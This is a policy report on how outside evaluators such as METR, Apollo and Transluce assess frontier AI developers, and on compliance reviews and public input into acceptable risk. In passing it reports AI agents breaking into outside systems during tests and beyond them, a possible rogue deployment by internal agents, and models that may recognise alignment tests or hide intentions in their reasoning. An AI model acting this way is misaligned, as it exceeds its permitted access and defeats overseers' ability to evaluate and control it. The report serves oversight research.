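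METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such obvious misbehaviour, since the company would probably notice something worse. METR could not rule out that a later model would behave well only because it had learned to avoid detection. It wrote that testers cannot settle this in a normal pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

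Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, declined to reach a formal conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation made with an AI model, Apollo declined because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. It had received its first checkpoint on 24 January, 12 days before the release. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, because readers would have assumed that Apollo had found nothing wrong if the card had only listed it among the testers.

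Companies can make outside results sound more conclusive than they are. In September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to examine whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found moderate gains over Claude Fable 5.1 and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR wrote that it had not tried to determine whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not assessed the model's alignment.

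In the summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gives its own finding, under its policy, on AI research and adds that external testing was "consistent with this determination". This is accurate but incomplete, and someone who read only the summary could easily think that METR had confirmed the company's judgement about its threshold.

METR later had much deeper access at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in November METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Any difference from September may partly reflect real change in the weeks between. But an outsider cannot measure the pace of a company's research by using one of its models for ten days, so the second investigation could address a question that the first could only approach indirectly. The published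 report left out some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can publish?

Developers decide whom to invite. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026) that experts worry about this because a company can avoid an assessor it expects to be difficult. The Seoul commitments do not prevent that.

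OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Google also pays its testers. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and usage. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that small assessors can come to depend on the companies they examine. They also warn about assessors who own shares in a developer or later take a job there, and they cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives pushed findings in management's favour.

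An assessor that refuses payment still depends on the company to invite it back. METR acknowledges this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of the four could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and wanting to keep good relations affected how hard it fought redactions. But none of the companies had the right to approve the report itself, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements.

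OpenAI's standard terms are stricter. In the contract excerpts it published in November 2025, assessors must get written approval before publishing their work. The outputs of non-public models are confidential, as is any work an assessor creates by using them. "Non-public" includes snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. An assessor who tested only an early checkpoint that was never released might therefore still need approval after the launch. The assessor could repeat the tests on the released model and publish those results freely.

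The terms of the agreement are confidential too. Assessors who have signed it may be unable to tell the public what they were allowed to do, so only the company can give the full explanation that Paragraph VIII calls for. OpenAI gave part of that explanation by publishing the excerpts.

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary, and METR approved the final text.

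### Why testing before release can come too late

All of this assumes the important date is the public release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a model can cause serious harm earlier. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its developer did not intend while staff used it for research, perhaps by sabotaging their work or copying itself to other computers.

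METR supports pre-release testing but wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to publish more about models they have not released. It compares advanced AI with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong precautions long before they have a product. Car makers, by contrast, can wait until just before sale to run crash tests, because the danger is mainly to the people who will use the car.

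By this standard, OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-5 came late. The company told the Future of Life Institute that the external tests ended after it had deployed the model broadly inside the company. xAI and Z.ai said their external tests ended before they did the same. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and a test timed for a product launch might not have taken place before the break-in.

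METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was an attempt to fix the timing by scheduling access independently of any launch. The four companies gave METR their most capable internal models, the raw chains of thought, and information about how they monitored AI agents. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make one that would be hard to shut down.

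#### Evaluators inside the company

The next step was to embed evaluators inside a developer, with continuing access to its staff, systems and records. By 15 October 2026, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public, but could not veto METR's findings.

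Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the highest tier and has employee-like access. Evaluators in the middle tier don't have that access, but they have similar publication rights to METR's and get more information than those in the lowest tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier.

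NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access too, but that the company's pilot is narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI staff. Transluce can read raw chains of thought and selected internal evaluations, and takes no fee.

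OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, so its public results will cover models that are already on sale. The full results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish which requests OpenAI refused, and it says it does not have employee-level access.

Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it selects the employees Apollo can speak to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. Apollo's staff must involve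 OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to meet other staff, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

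Staff may also be wary of talking to assessors. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Even if the two were wrong, former colleagues who believe them would probably hesitate to speak to an assessor.

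### What outside testing can cost

Deeper access makes testing more useful but riskier for the developer. Stein-Perlman noted in 2024 that early sharing could leak product plans or examples of a model misbehaving, and that Anthropic had said working with METR required significant engineering support. He accepted that deep access might be hard to provide but did not see why sharing an API would be hard. Attackers also target assessors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

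Hacking tests created a more serious problem. In 2026, Anthropic's models reached the systems of real companies during evaluations run with the security firm Irregular. Agents in UK AISI's tests had similarly acted against real targets. Anthropic disclosed the breaches in July and said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

A halt was a reasonable response, but while it lasted, Anthropic had less independent evidence about one of its models' most worrying abilities. Secure test environments would help outside assessment more than another promise of access, and developers also need them for their own tests.

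### What academics get

Most academics get access much later than private assessors, and get much less of it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI both had programmes offering researchers free API use, typically worth up to $1,000, though Anthropic sometimes gave more. Researchers still had to follow the usual usage policies. The institute found no comparable programme at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI.

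A $1,000 credit pays for many short questions but very few long tasks. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). Spread over the 3,000 runs in the earlier example, the credit would cover about 16,700 tokens of output per run, before counting the cost of the input. It would pay for only five runs of UK AISI's Zero Energy simulation, where a GPT-6.2 Astra run typically cost $168.

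Academics have more freedom with models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are public. Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models by July 2025, so any researcher with enough computing power could retrain the models or remove their safeguards. Some studies require this access. But a company cannot recall published weights, so anything researchers find comes too late to affect that release.

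Individual researchers rarely received employee-level access. The institute's example was Ryan Greenblatt. Anthropic had given him this access, but he worked for Redwood Research, not a university.

The institute's account of the credit programmes includes no step at which a researcher's results enter a company's risk assessment. The company's staff may or may not read the published paper and act on it. Academics have a clearer route as invited specialists, though the company picks them and decides which model they see. OpenAI included its biology panel's scores in its pre-release assessments of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, but did not say how many of the panel's members came from universities.

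## Have civil society and the public taken part?

Yes, but the public has mostly advised companies on how chatbots and AI agents should behave, and has had almost no say in how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta ran five exercises to gather such advice between 2023 and 2025, with about 4,900 participants in all. None of the five covered safety frameworks or thresholds for severe risk, and there is no well-publicised case of a signatory consulting the public on either.

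Civil society has taken part more than the public has, if the term includes technical non-profits such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce. But developers invite these groups for their expertise, and they don't represent workers, patients or anyone else a model might harm. Campaign groups have mostly had to press developers from outside, as PauseAI UK did with its letter to Google DeepMind. No company names civil society in the framework passages that METR compared.

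"Public involvement" can mean different things. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous chemistry instructions when a user disguises the request. The public could advise the company on whether the chatbot should refuse doubtful chemistry questions or ask what the answer is for. A user could report that a disguised request had worked. People could also help decide how rare such failures must be before the company releases the model. Only this last role involves judging what risk is acceptable. The user's report provides evidence for that judgement, and the advice on how the chatbot should respond may have no bearing on it.

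### What the companies asked

The figures in the table come from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) by Huang, Liao and colleagues, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), and Meta's overview of its Community Forums.

| Exercise | Participants | Question | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Which rules should a chatbot follow? | An experimental model trained on the answers |
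| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four replies to a prompt is best? | Some edits to OpenAI's rules for its models |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What principles should guide how generative AI engages with users? | None named in the overview |
| Meta, 2024 | 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | How should AI agents personalise their help and interact with users? | None named in the overview |
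| Meta and five other companies, 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | How should people use AI agents, and where are they most valuable? | None named in the overview |

#### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution", written principles for their behaviour. It acknowledged that its developers had an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values because they had written the constitution themselves. It therefore worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask members of the public to help pick rules for an AI chatbot, as Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records.

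Participants voted on statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and anything out of scope, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

The researchers then sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions and gave each statement a consensus score by estimating the share of each group that would agree with it and multiplying the two shares. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. This method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also favours uncontroversial rules. A statement about how much danger to accept in return for faster medical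 research might well have split the groups and missed the cut-off.

About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well in language and maths. This is good evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, but the researchers did not ask participants whether the model was safe enough to release.

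In January 2026, Anthropic began moving its constitution away from a simple list of principles (Nolan, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, 2026). *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique on the California Law Review's website, argues that such a thorough document seems to settle questions that should stay open to public debate, and that it makes Anthropic the one who decides them.

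#### OpenAI's grants and rankings

OpenAI started by paying others to develop democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and awarded them grants of $100,000, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One team found that more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans supported some guidelines, including ones on vaccine information. Many teams found that opinions shifted often, sometimes from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A single online poll would therefore be a poor basis for a risk threshold.

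OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input on model behaviour into its systems. In the 2025 exercise, participants each ranked replies to between five and 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, and explained their rankings. They did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

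OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check its final proposals with the participants, so nobody outside the company confirmed that it had understood their views. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. Participants judged each behaviour separately, without weighing one principle against another, although decisions about acceptable risk consist largely of such weighing.

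#### Meta's forums

Participants in Meta's Community Forums read briefing materials, discuss the topic in groups of eight to ten and question experts. They answer the same survey before and after the forum, so the organisers can see whether opinions changed. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps design and run the forums.

The 2025 forum involved three signatories (Meta, Microsoft and Cohere) as well as Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says that civil society groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

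The participants judged milder risks than those the Seoul commitments cover. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the user had to give final approval. Thresholds in safety frameworks have a similar structure, so ordinary people can reason in these terms when they have time and information.

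It is harder to see what the companies did with the answers. Meta's overview lists only one product change, a tool that detects speech in public virtual worlds, which came from an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse. Meta says findings from its forums can take time to influence decisions.

### Bug bounties and public red-teaming

Bug bounties come closest to risk assessment, because outsiders look for dangerous faults in a real system. Anthropic's, for instance, reward people who find ways around a model's safeguards. Public red-teaming is similar, but the organiser may open a model to attack for a few days without offering a reward.

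The company that runs a bounty chooses the model, decides who can enter and defines what counts as a success. It might pay for a prompt that gets past its filters on biological weapons but reject a report that the model manipulates lonely users. An entrant can object that the company is looking for the wrong danger but can't change the rules.

A successful attack proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but finding none is weak evidence that the safeguard works, as it is in short pre-release tests. The company then uses the entrants' results to decide whether the safeguard is good enough and what to do about it. If two of 400 entrants get through, the safeguard has stopped most of them, but two successes could still be too many if a single attacker could kill thousands.

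Companies could give the public more influence by letting it choose which dangers to look for. OpenAI's grant teams worked on projects including platforms for crowdsourced audits of AI models. A company could use such a platform to ask people which dangers worry them before it writes the rules of a bounty.

### The criticism in Seoul

Civil society groups complained at the time of the summit that the people AI would affect had been left out. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the lack of trade union and civil society representation at Bletchley had not necessarily been remedied. He said civil society also had relatively little involvement in leading the new government safety institutes. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, which campaigns for public participation in decisions about data and AI,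 wanted a place for affected communities and for workers, including those "on the sharp end".

Cantwell-Corn also thought that companies had narrowed the range of expert opinion, because they fund much academic research and control the computing power it needs. Adding more experts would not solve this if most had come through the same few companies and laboratories.

This criticism was aimed mainly at the summits and institutes, not at Paragraph VIII, which names civil society and the public. But the paragraph's "if at all" meant that it did little to answer the criticism. Both organisations have since backed the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put citizens' deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and the Ada Lovelace Institute is a supporter.

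### Which decisions need vetted experts?

There are good reasons to keep some risk assessment among a small number of vetted people. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may produce instructions that would help an attacker. Testers may need a helpful-only model, which would be dangerous if it leaked, and each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. The work also takes skill, because an untrained tester could easily conclude that a model lacks an ability when the prompt or the test software was at fault.

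These reasons are strong for test questions, raw results and access to unreleased models, but much weaker for thresholds. Companies publish their thresholds in their safety frameworks, so a public consultation on them would not reveal a secret. People also don't need to know how to make a pathogen to have a view on whether a company should release a model that could help an amateur make one.

Suppose experts estimate that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000. These figures are invented, and producing real ones would take specialist knowledge and perhaps secret intelligence. The added risk averages 0.2 deaths a year (0.0002 × 1,000). Some people would accept that for a useful product. Others would say that a rare disaster is worse than its average death toll suggests, or that the people who might die never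 agreed to the risk. Biologists and security specialists have no special authority to settle that disagreement.

In practice the two are harder to separate. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, so a citizens' panel would depend on the experts who briefed it, and a company that wrote the briefing could steer the panel's answer. OpenAI raised a related problem in 2025. Its internal reviewers considered dangers, such as mass manipulation, that participants could not see in individual prompts, and the company wanted more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes. These problems are reasons for better briefings and independent organisers, but they don't show that the company should decide alone.

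Time is a more serious constraint. A panel that needs three months could not rule on every release, but it could advise on a framework that the company reviews once a year. The company would also have to choose which public to ask, because a model sold worldwide can harm people far from the developer's home country. Huang and colleagues warned that the AI constitution they based on Americans' views was unlikely to reflect the views of other countries' publics.

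### Who says how much risk is acceptable?

At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, the speaker, Julie Menin, questioned AI companies about a remark Sam Altman had made to Politico the day before, that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. She asked why the public should accept that trade-off, according to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important for as many people as possible to benefit from the technology.

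Menin also asked the companies to put a number on the worst-case risk. Dwyer said she didn't know, and that a 1%, 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable, according to Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer's answer rules out a 1% risk but leaves open whether OpenAI would accept a risk of one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

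In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make this choice. She cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The polls are strong evidence that people want more caution, but they don't show where people would set a threshold after hearing about the benefits they might lose.

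Two proposals from 2026 would give randomly chosen citizens a formal role. In one, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 Americans who would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions for models. A company would have to adopt one of them to qualify for federal contracts. This training would partly answer the objection that the public lacks the necessary skill, but the council would be choosing rules for how models behave rather than assessing their risks.

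In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) comes closer to the question of acceptable risk by proposing a citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance. The assembly would be independent of the companies and of national governments. OpenAI had thanked her in its 2024 report on the grants, but it had not asked the public that question in its own exercises.

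## Has anyone outside checked the frameworks and whether companies follow them?

Outside checks have been only partial. METR has reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models pose little risk, and it has tested safety systems inside Anthropic and OpenAI. This work reveals more about a company than a model test does, but it does not review whether the company follows its safety framework. Anthropic and G42 each promised a yearly outside review, but it is unconfirmed whether either has taken place.

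### What a model test can't show

Suppose Larkmoor, the invented developer, promises in its framework to test each new model's hacking skills before its staff start using it. In August an outside assessor tests the latest model and finds it well below the danger threshold. But Larkmoor's access logs record engineers using the model from 3 June, and the company didn't run its own test until 20 June. Larkmoor therefore broke its framework for 17 days, which the assessor could not have discovered by testing the model.

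Conversely, Larkmoor could run every test on time, collect every signature and still release a dangerous model because its threshold is too high. A reviewer who checked only whether the company followed its framework would find nothing wrong.

Someone testing a model mainly needs access to it, computing power and time. Someone checking whether a company follows its framework needs dated test results, a record of who approved each decision, and interviews with staff who know whether the written process matches what happened. Someone judging whether the framework is adequate can start with the published text, but also needs a standard for how strict a framework should be.

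### The yearly reviews at Anthropic and G42

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised a yearly third-party compliance review. Version 3 includes almost the same promise. The external reviews of Risk Reports are in addition to this yearly review.

At least one review of Anthropic's compliance with its policy should have been due by November 2026, 18 months after version 2.2 of the policy. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports up to 5 November, but no compliance reviews. This list is weak evidence that none took place, because Anthropic could have hired an accounting or law firm and did not promise to publish the result. Anthropic could name the reviewer and the date without revealing anything sensitive, which would let readers check whether it kept its promise.

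G42's "annual external review" is also unconfirmed, and it is less clear what the reviewer would do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* counts it as a compliance review, alongside Anthropic's. But G42's wording is about whether the framework is adequate, so G42 could keep its promise by having a reviewer compare the framework with industry standards, without checking the company's records.

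### How a compliance review could work

Aidan Homewood of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 13 co-authors wrote that paper in 2025 because they found no practical guidance on such reviews. They suggest three versions of the review, from the cheapest to the most thorough.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
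| What evidence do they see? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| How do they judge compliance? | Grade each promise as written | Use a short set of specific checks | Use a detailed set of specific checks |
| What becomes public? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What follows a failure? | No delay to the company's plans | Delay to certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay to certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
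| When? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Anthropic's promise settles only the timing. The company could keep it with the minimalist option in every other row.

#### Reviewers and evidence

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have experience with compliance work and handling confidential information but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but had never carried out a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combining the two types of firm, although staff may then be unsure who is responsible for what.

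Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows how it carried out those intentions. Operational evidence comes from watching the work, for example by attending meetings or following a task from start to finish. Technical evidence includes system logs, test results and the models themselves.

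Larkmoor's board minutes might record a decision to test every model before internal use, and an internal report might date the test to 20 June. The reviewer would probably need the system logs to discover that engineers had started using the model on 3 June, so Larkmoor could easily pass a minimalist review.

#### Turning promises into checks

A reviewer can grade promises directly, with marks such as "compliant" or "partially compliant". This takes little effort and is easy for outsiders to follow, but two reviewers could reasonably give different marks for a vague promise.

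Alternatively, the company can translate each promise into controls, which are specific measures a reviewer can look for. If the framework requires the argument for a model's safety to stay accurate after release, the controls might include having two named people monitor it and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The reviewer checks a random sample of controls and records whether each is in place. The authors also considered scoring each process on a five-level maturity scale, but thought this probably went further than a compliance review needed to.

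Controls don't help much if the promise is optional. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making its final decisions. Anthropic could consult nobody and still comply. They suggest stating the conditions under which the company must consult someone, which would take little effort and give a reviewer something definite to check. Many of the conditional promises in other companies' frameworks need the same change.

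#### What a review could cost

The paper acknowledges that reviewers create security risks. It cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. According to the paper, in one case an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a fault during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's stored data. Companies can reduce this risk by recording which files reviewers open and limiting each reviewer's access.

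Reviews also take up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers. Some of this work is the same however narrow the review is, so it takes up a larger share of small developers' staff time. Employees may hold back information because they fear their managers or a lawsuit. If reviews happen on a fixed schedule, employees may also follow the rules more carefully just before the reviewer arrives.

A review can wrongly fail a company, which brings it bad publicity. Wrongly passing one may be worse for everyone else, because people will trust safeguards that don't exist. The paper warns that reviewers want to keep large clients, and that a reviewer who also sells the company other services has a conflict of interest.

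These are good reasons to limit what a reviewer takes away and what the company publishes, but weaker reasons to have no review, since banks and cloud companies already let outsiders inspect sensitive systems. There is also some evidence that a review can help before it begins, because research has found that employees performed better when they expected an audit.

### What outsiders can judge from the published text

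Outsiders don't need special access to see what a framework leaves out. METR compared the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 and recorded which elements each contained.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

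METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. This is a serious gap, although a framework could define a threshold in some other way. The last row matters almost as much, because testers who make little effort to bring out a model's abilities may place a dangerous model below a sensible threshold.

The frameworks also cover different risks. G42's initial list has only biological threats and hacking, while Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A short list might suit a company whose models are much less capable than the leading ones, but the company would need to add to it as its models improved.

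This kind of comparison can show that a framework is incomplete, but not that it is good enough. METR checked whether the frameworks included thresholds but didn't assess whether those thresholds were low enough. It also worked from public documents, so a company couldn't cite the comparison as evidence that it had involved outsiders. Homewood and colleagues left the question of adequacy for a separate paper.

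### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. A confidentiality agreement covered this early work, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a release.

METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were much closer to an audit, because METR saw more of the company's evidence than the public did and published an opinion on whether that evidence supported the company's conclusion.

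#### The pilot in October 2025

Anthropic published the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for requirements it might later set for itself. In it, Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its models contributing to a later catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative.

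Anthropic released two reviews with its pilot sabotage risk report, one by its own staff and one by METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was left out of the public version.

#### Claude Opus 4.6 and sabotage

In March 2026, METR reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw the unredacted text and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR (2026) found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

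METR disagreed mainly with Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal whether a model acts against its developer's intentions. It thought the model might have recognised the tests and behaved better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there could be more. It recommended studying both problems more closely, including whether the model might hide harmful intentions in its written reasoning.

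METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about the model, but Anthropic did not have it when deciding to release Opus 4.6.

#### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

METR's 8 May review was more critical. It covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, on whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

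METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion because the survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of the work.

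METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the report's evidence for it was inadequate. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release in February, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field.

The review also arrived late, a month after Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that neither the report nor the review applies to that model.

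METR published two versions of each of its March and May reviews. One covers Anthropic's report as METR received it, and the other accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. This is sensible because Anthropic could correct its report while readers could still see the original faults. The expected changes also suggest that the reviews had some influence, at least on what Anthropic wrote.

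#### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. That month, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review, and he urged it to do so next time. METR later published reviews of two sections, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on automated research (5 November). The dates don't show whether the Trust requested these reviews or Anthropic arranged them itself.

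In all of these reviews, METR responded to an argument Anthropic had written. This is a good way to find errors in the argument, but a reviewer may miss a danger the company left out. METR did notice one in May, when it raised the possibility that research could speed up before it was fully automated. A sound argument about risk also doesn't prove that a company followed its framework, since Anthropic could miss a testing deadline and still be right that its model was safe.

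### The Frontier Risk Report

METR chose the questions for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. "Means" covers what the agents could do, "motive" why they might try, and "opportunity" whether the company's controls would stop them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the means and motive for a small rogue deployment. METR itself calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date.

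The companies had no say over METR's conclusions but some control over which evidence was published. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence to be released, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, on a site that collects posts about AI. This was a reasonable compromise for a voluntary project, but a conclusion is harder for readers to check if a company has withheld the evidence behind it.

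The project examined companies as well as models, because an agent's opportunity to cause harm depends on its permissions and how it is monitored. But METR was assessing one kind of risk and did not check whether each company had kept the promises in its framework.

### How much confidence these checks justify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far people can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation, including its security and decisions.

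- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice in January 2026. The authors recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the company's risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** were not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

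Under these descriptions, testing a model through an API provides AAL-1 at most. METR's spring reviews of Anthropic's risk reports probably belong at AAL-1 too. Although METR saw unredacted text, it depended largely on evidence Anthropic gathered. The *Frontier Risk Report* came closer to AAL-2, since METR ran its own tests on internal models at four companies. These placements are approximate, because the levels describe full audits and each of METR's projects covered only some of a company's risks.

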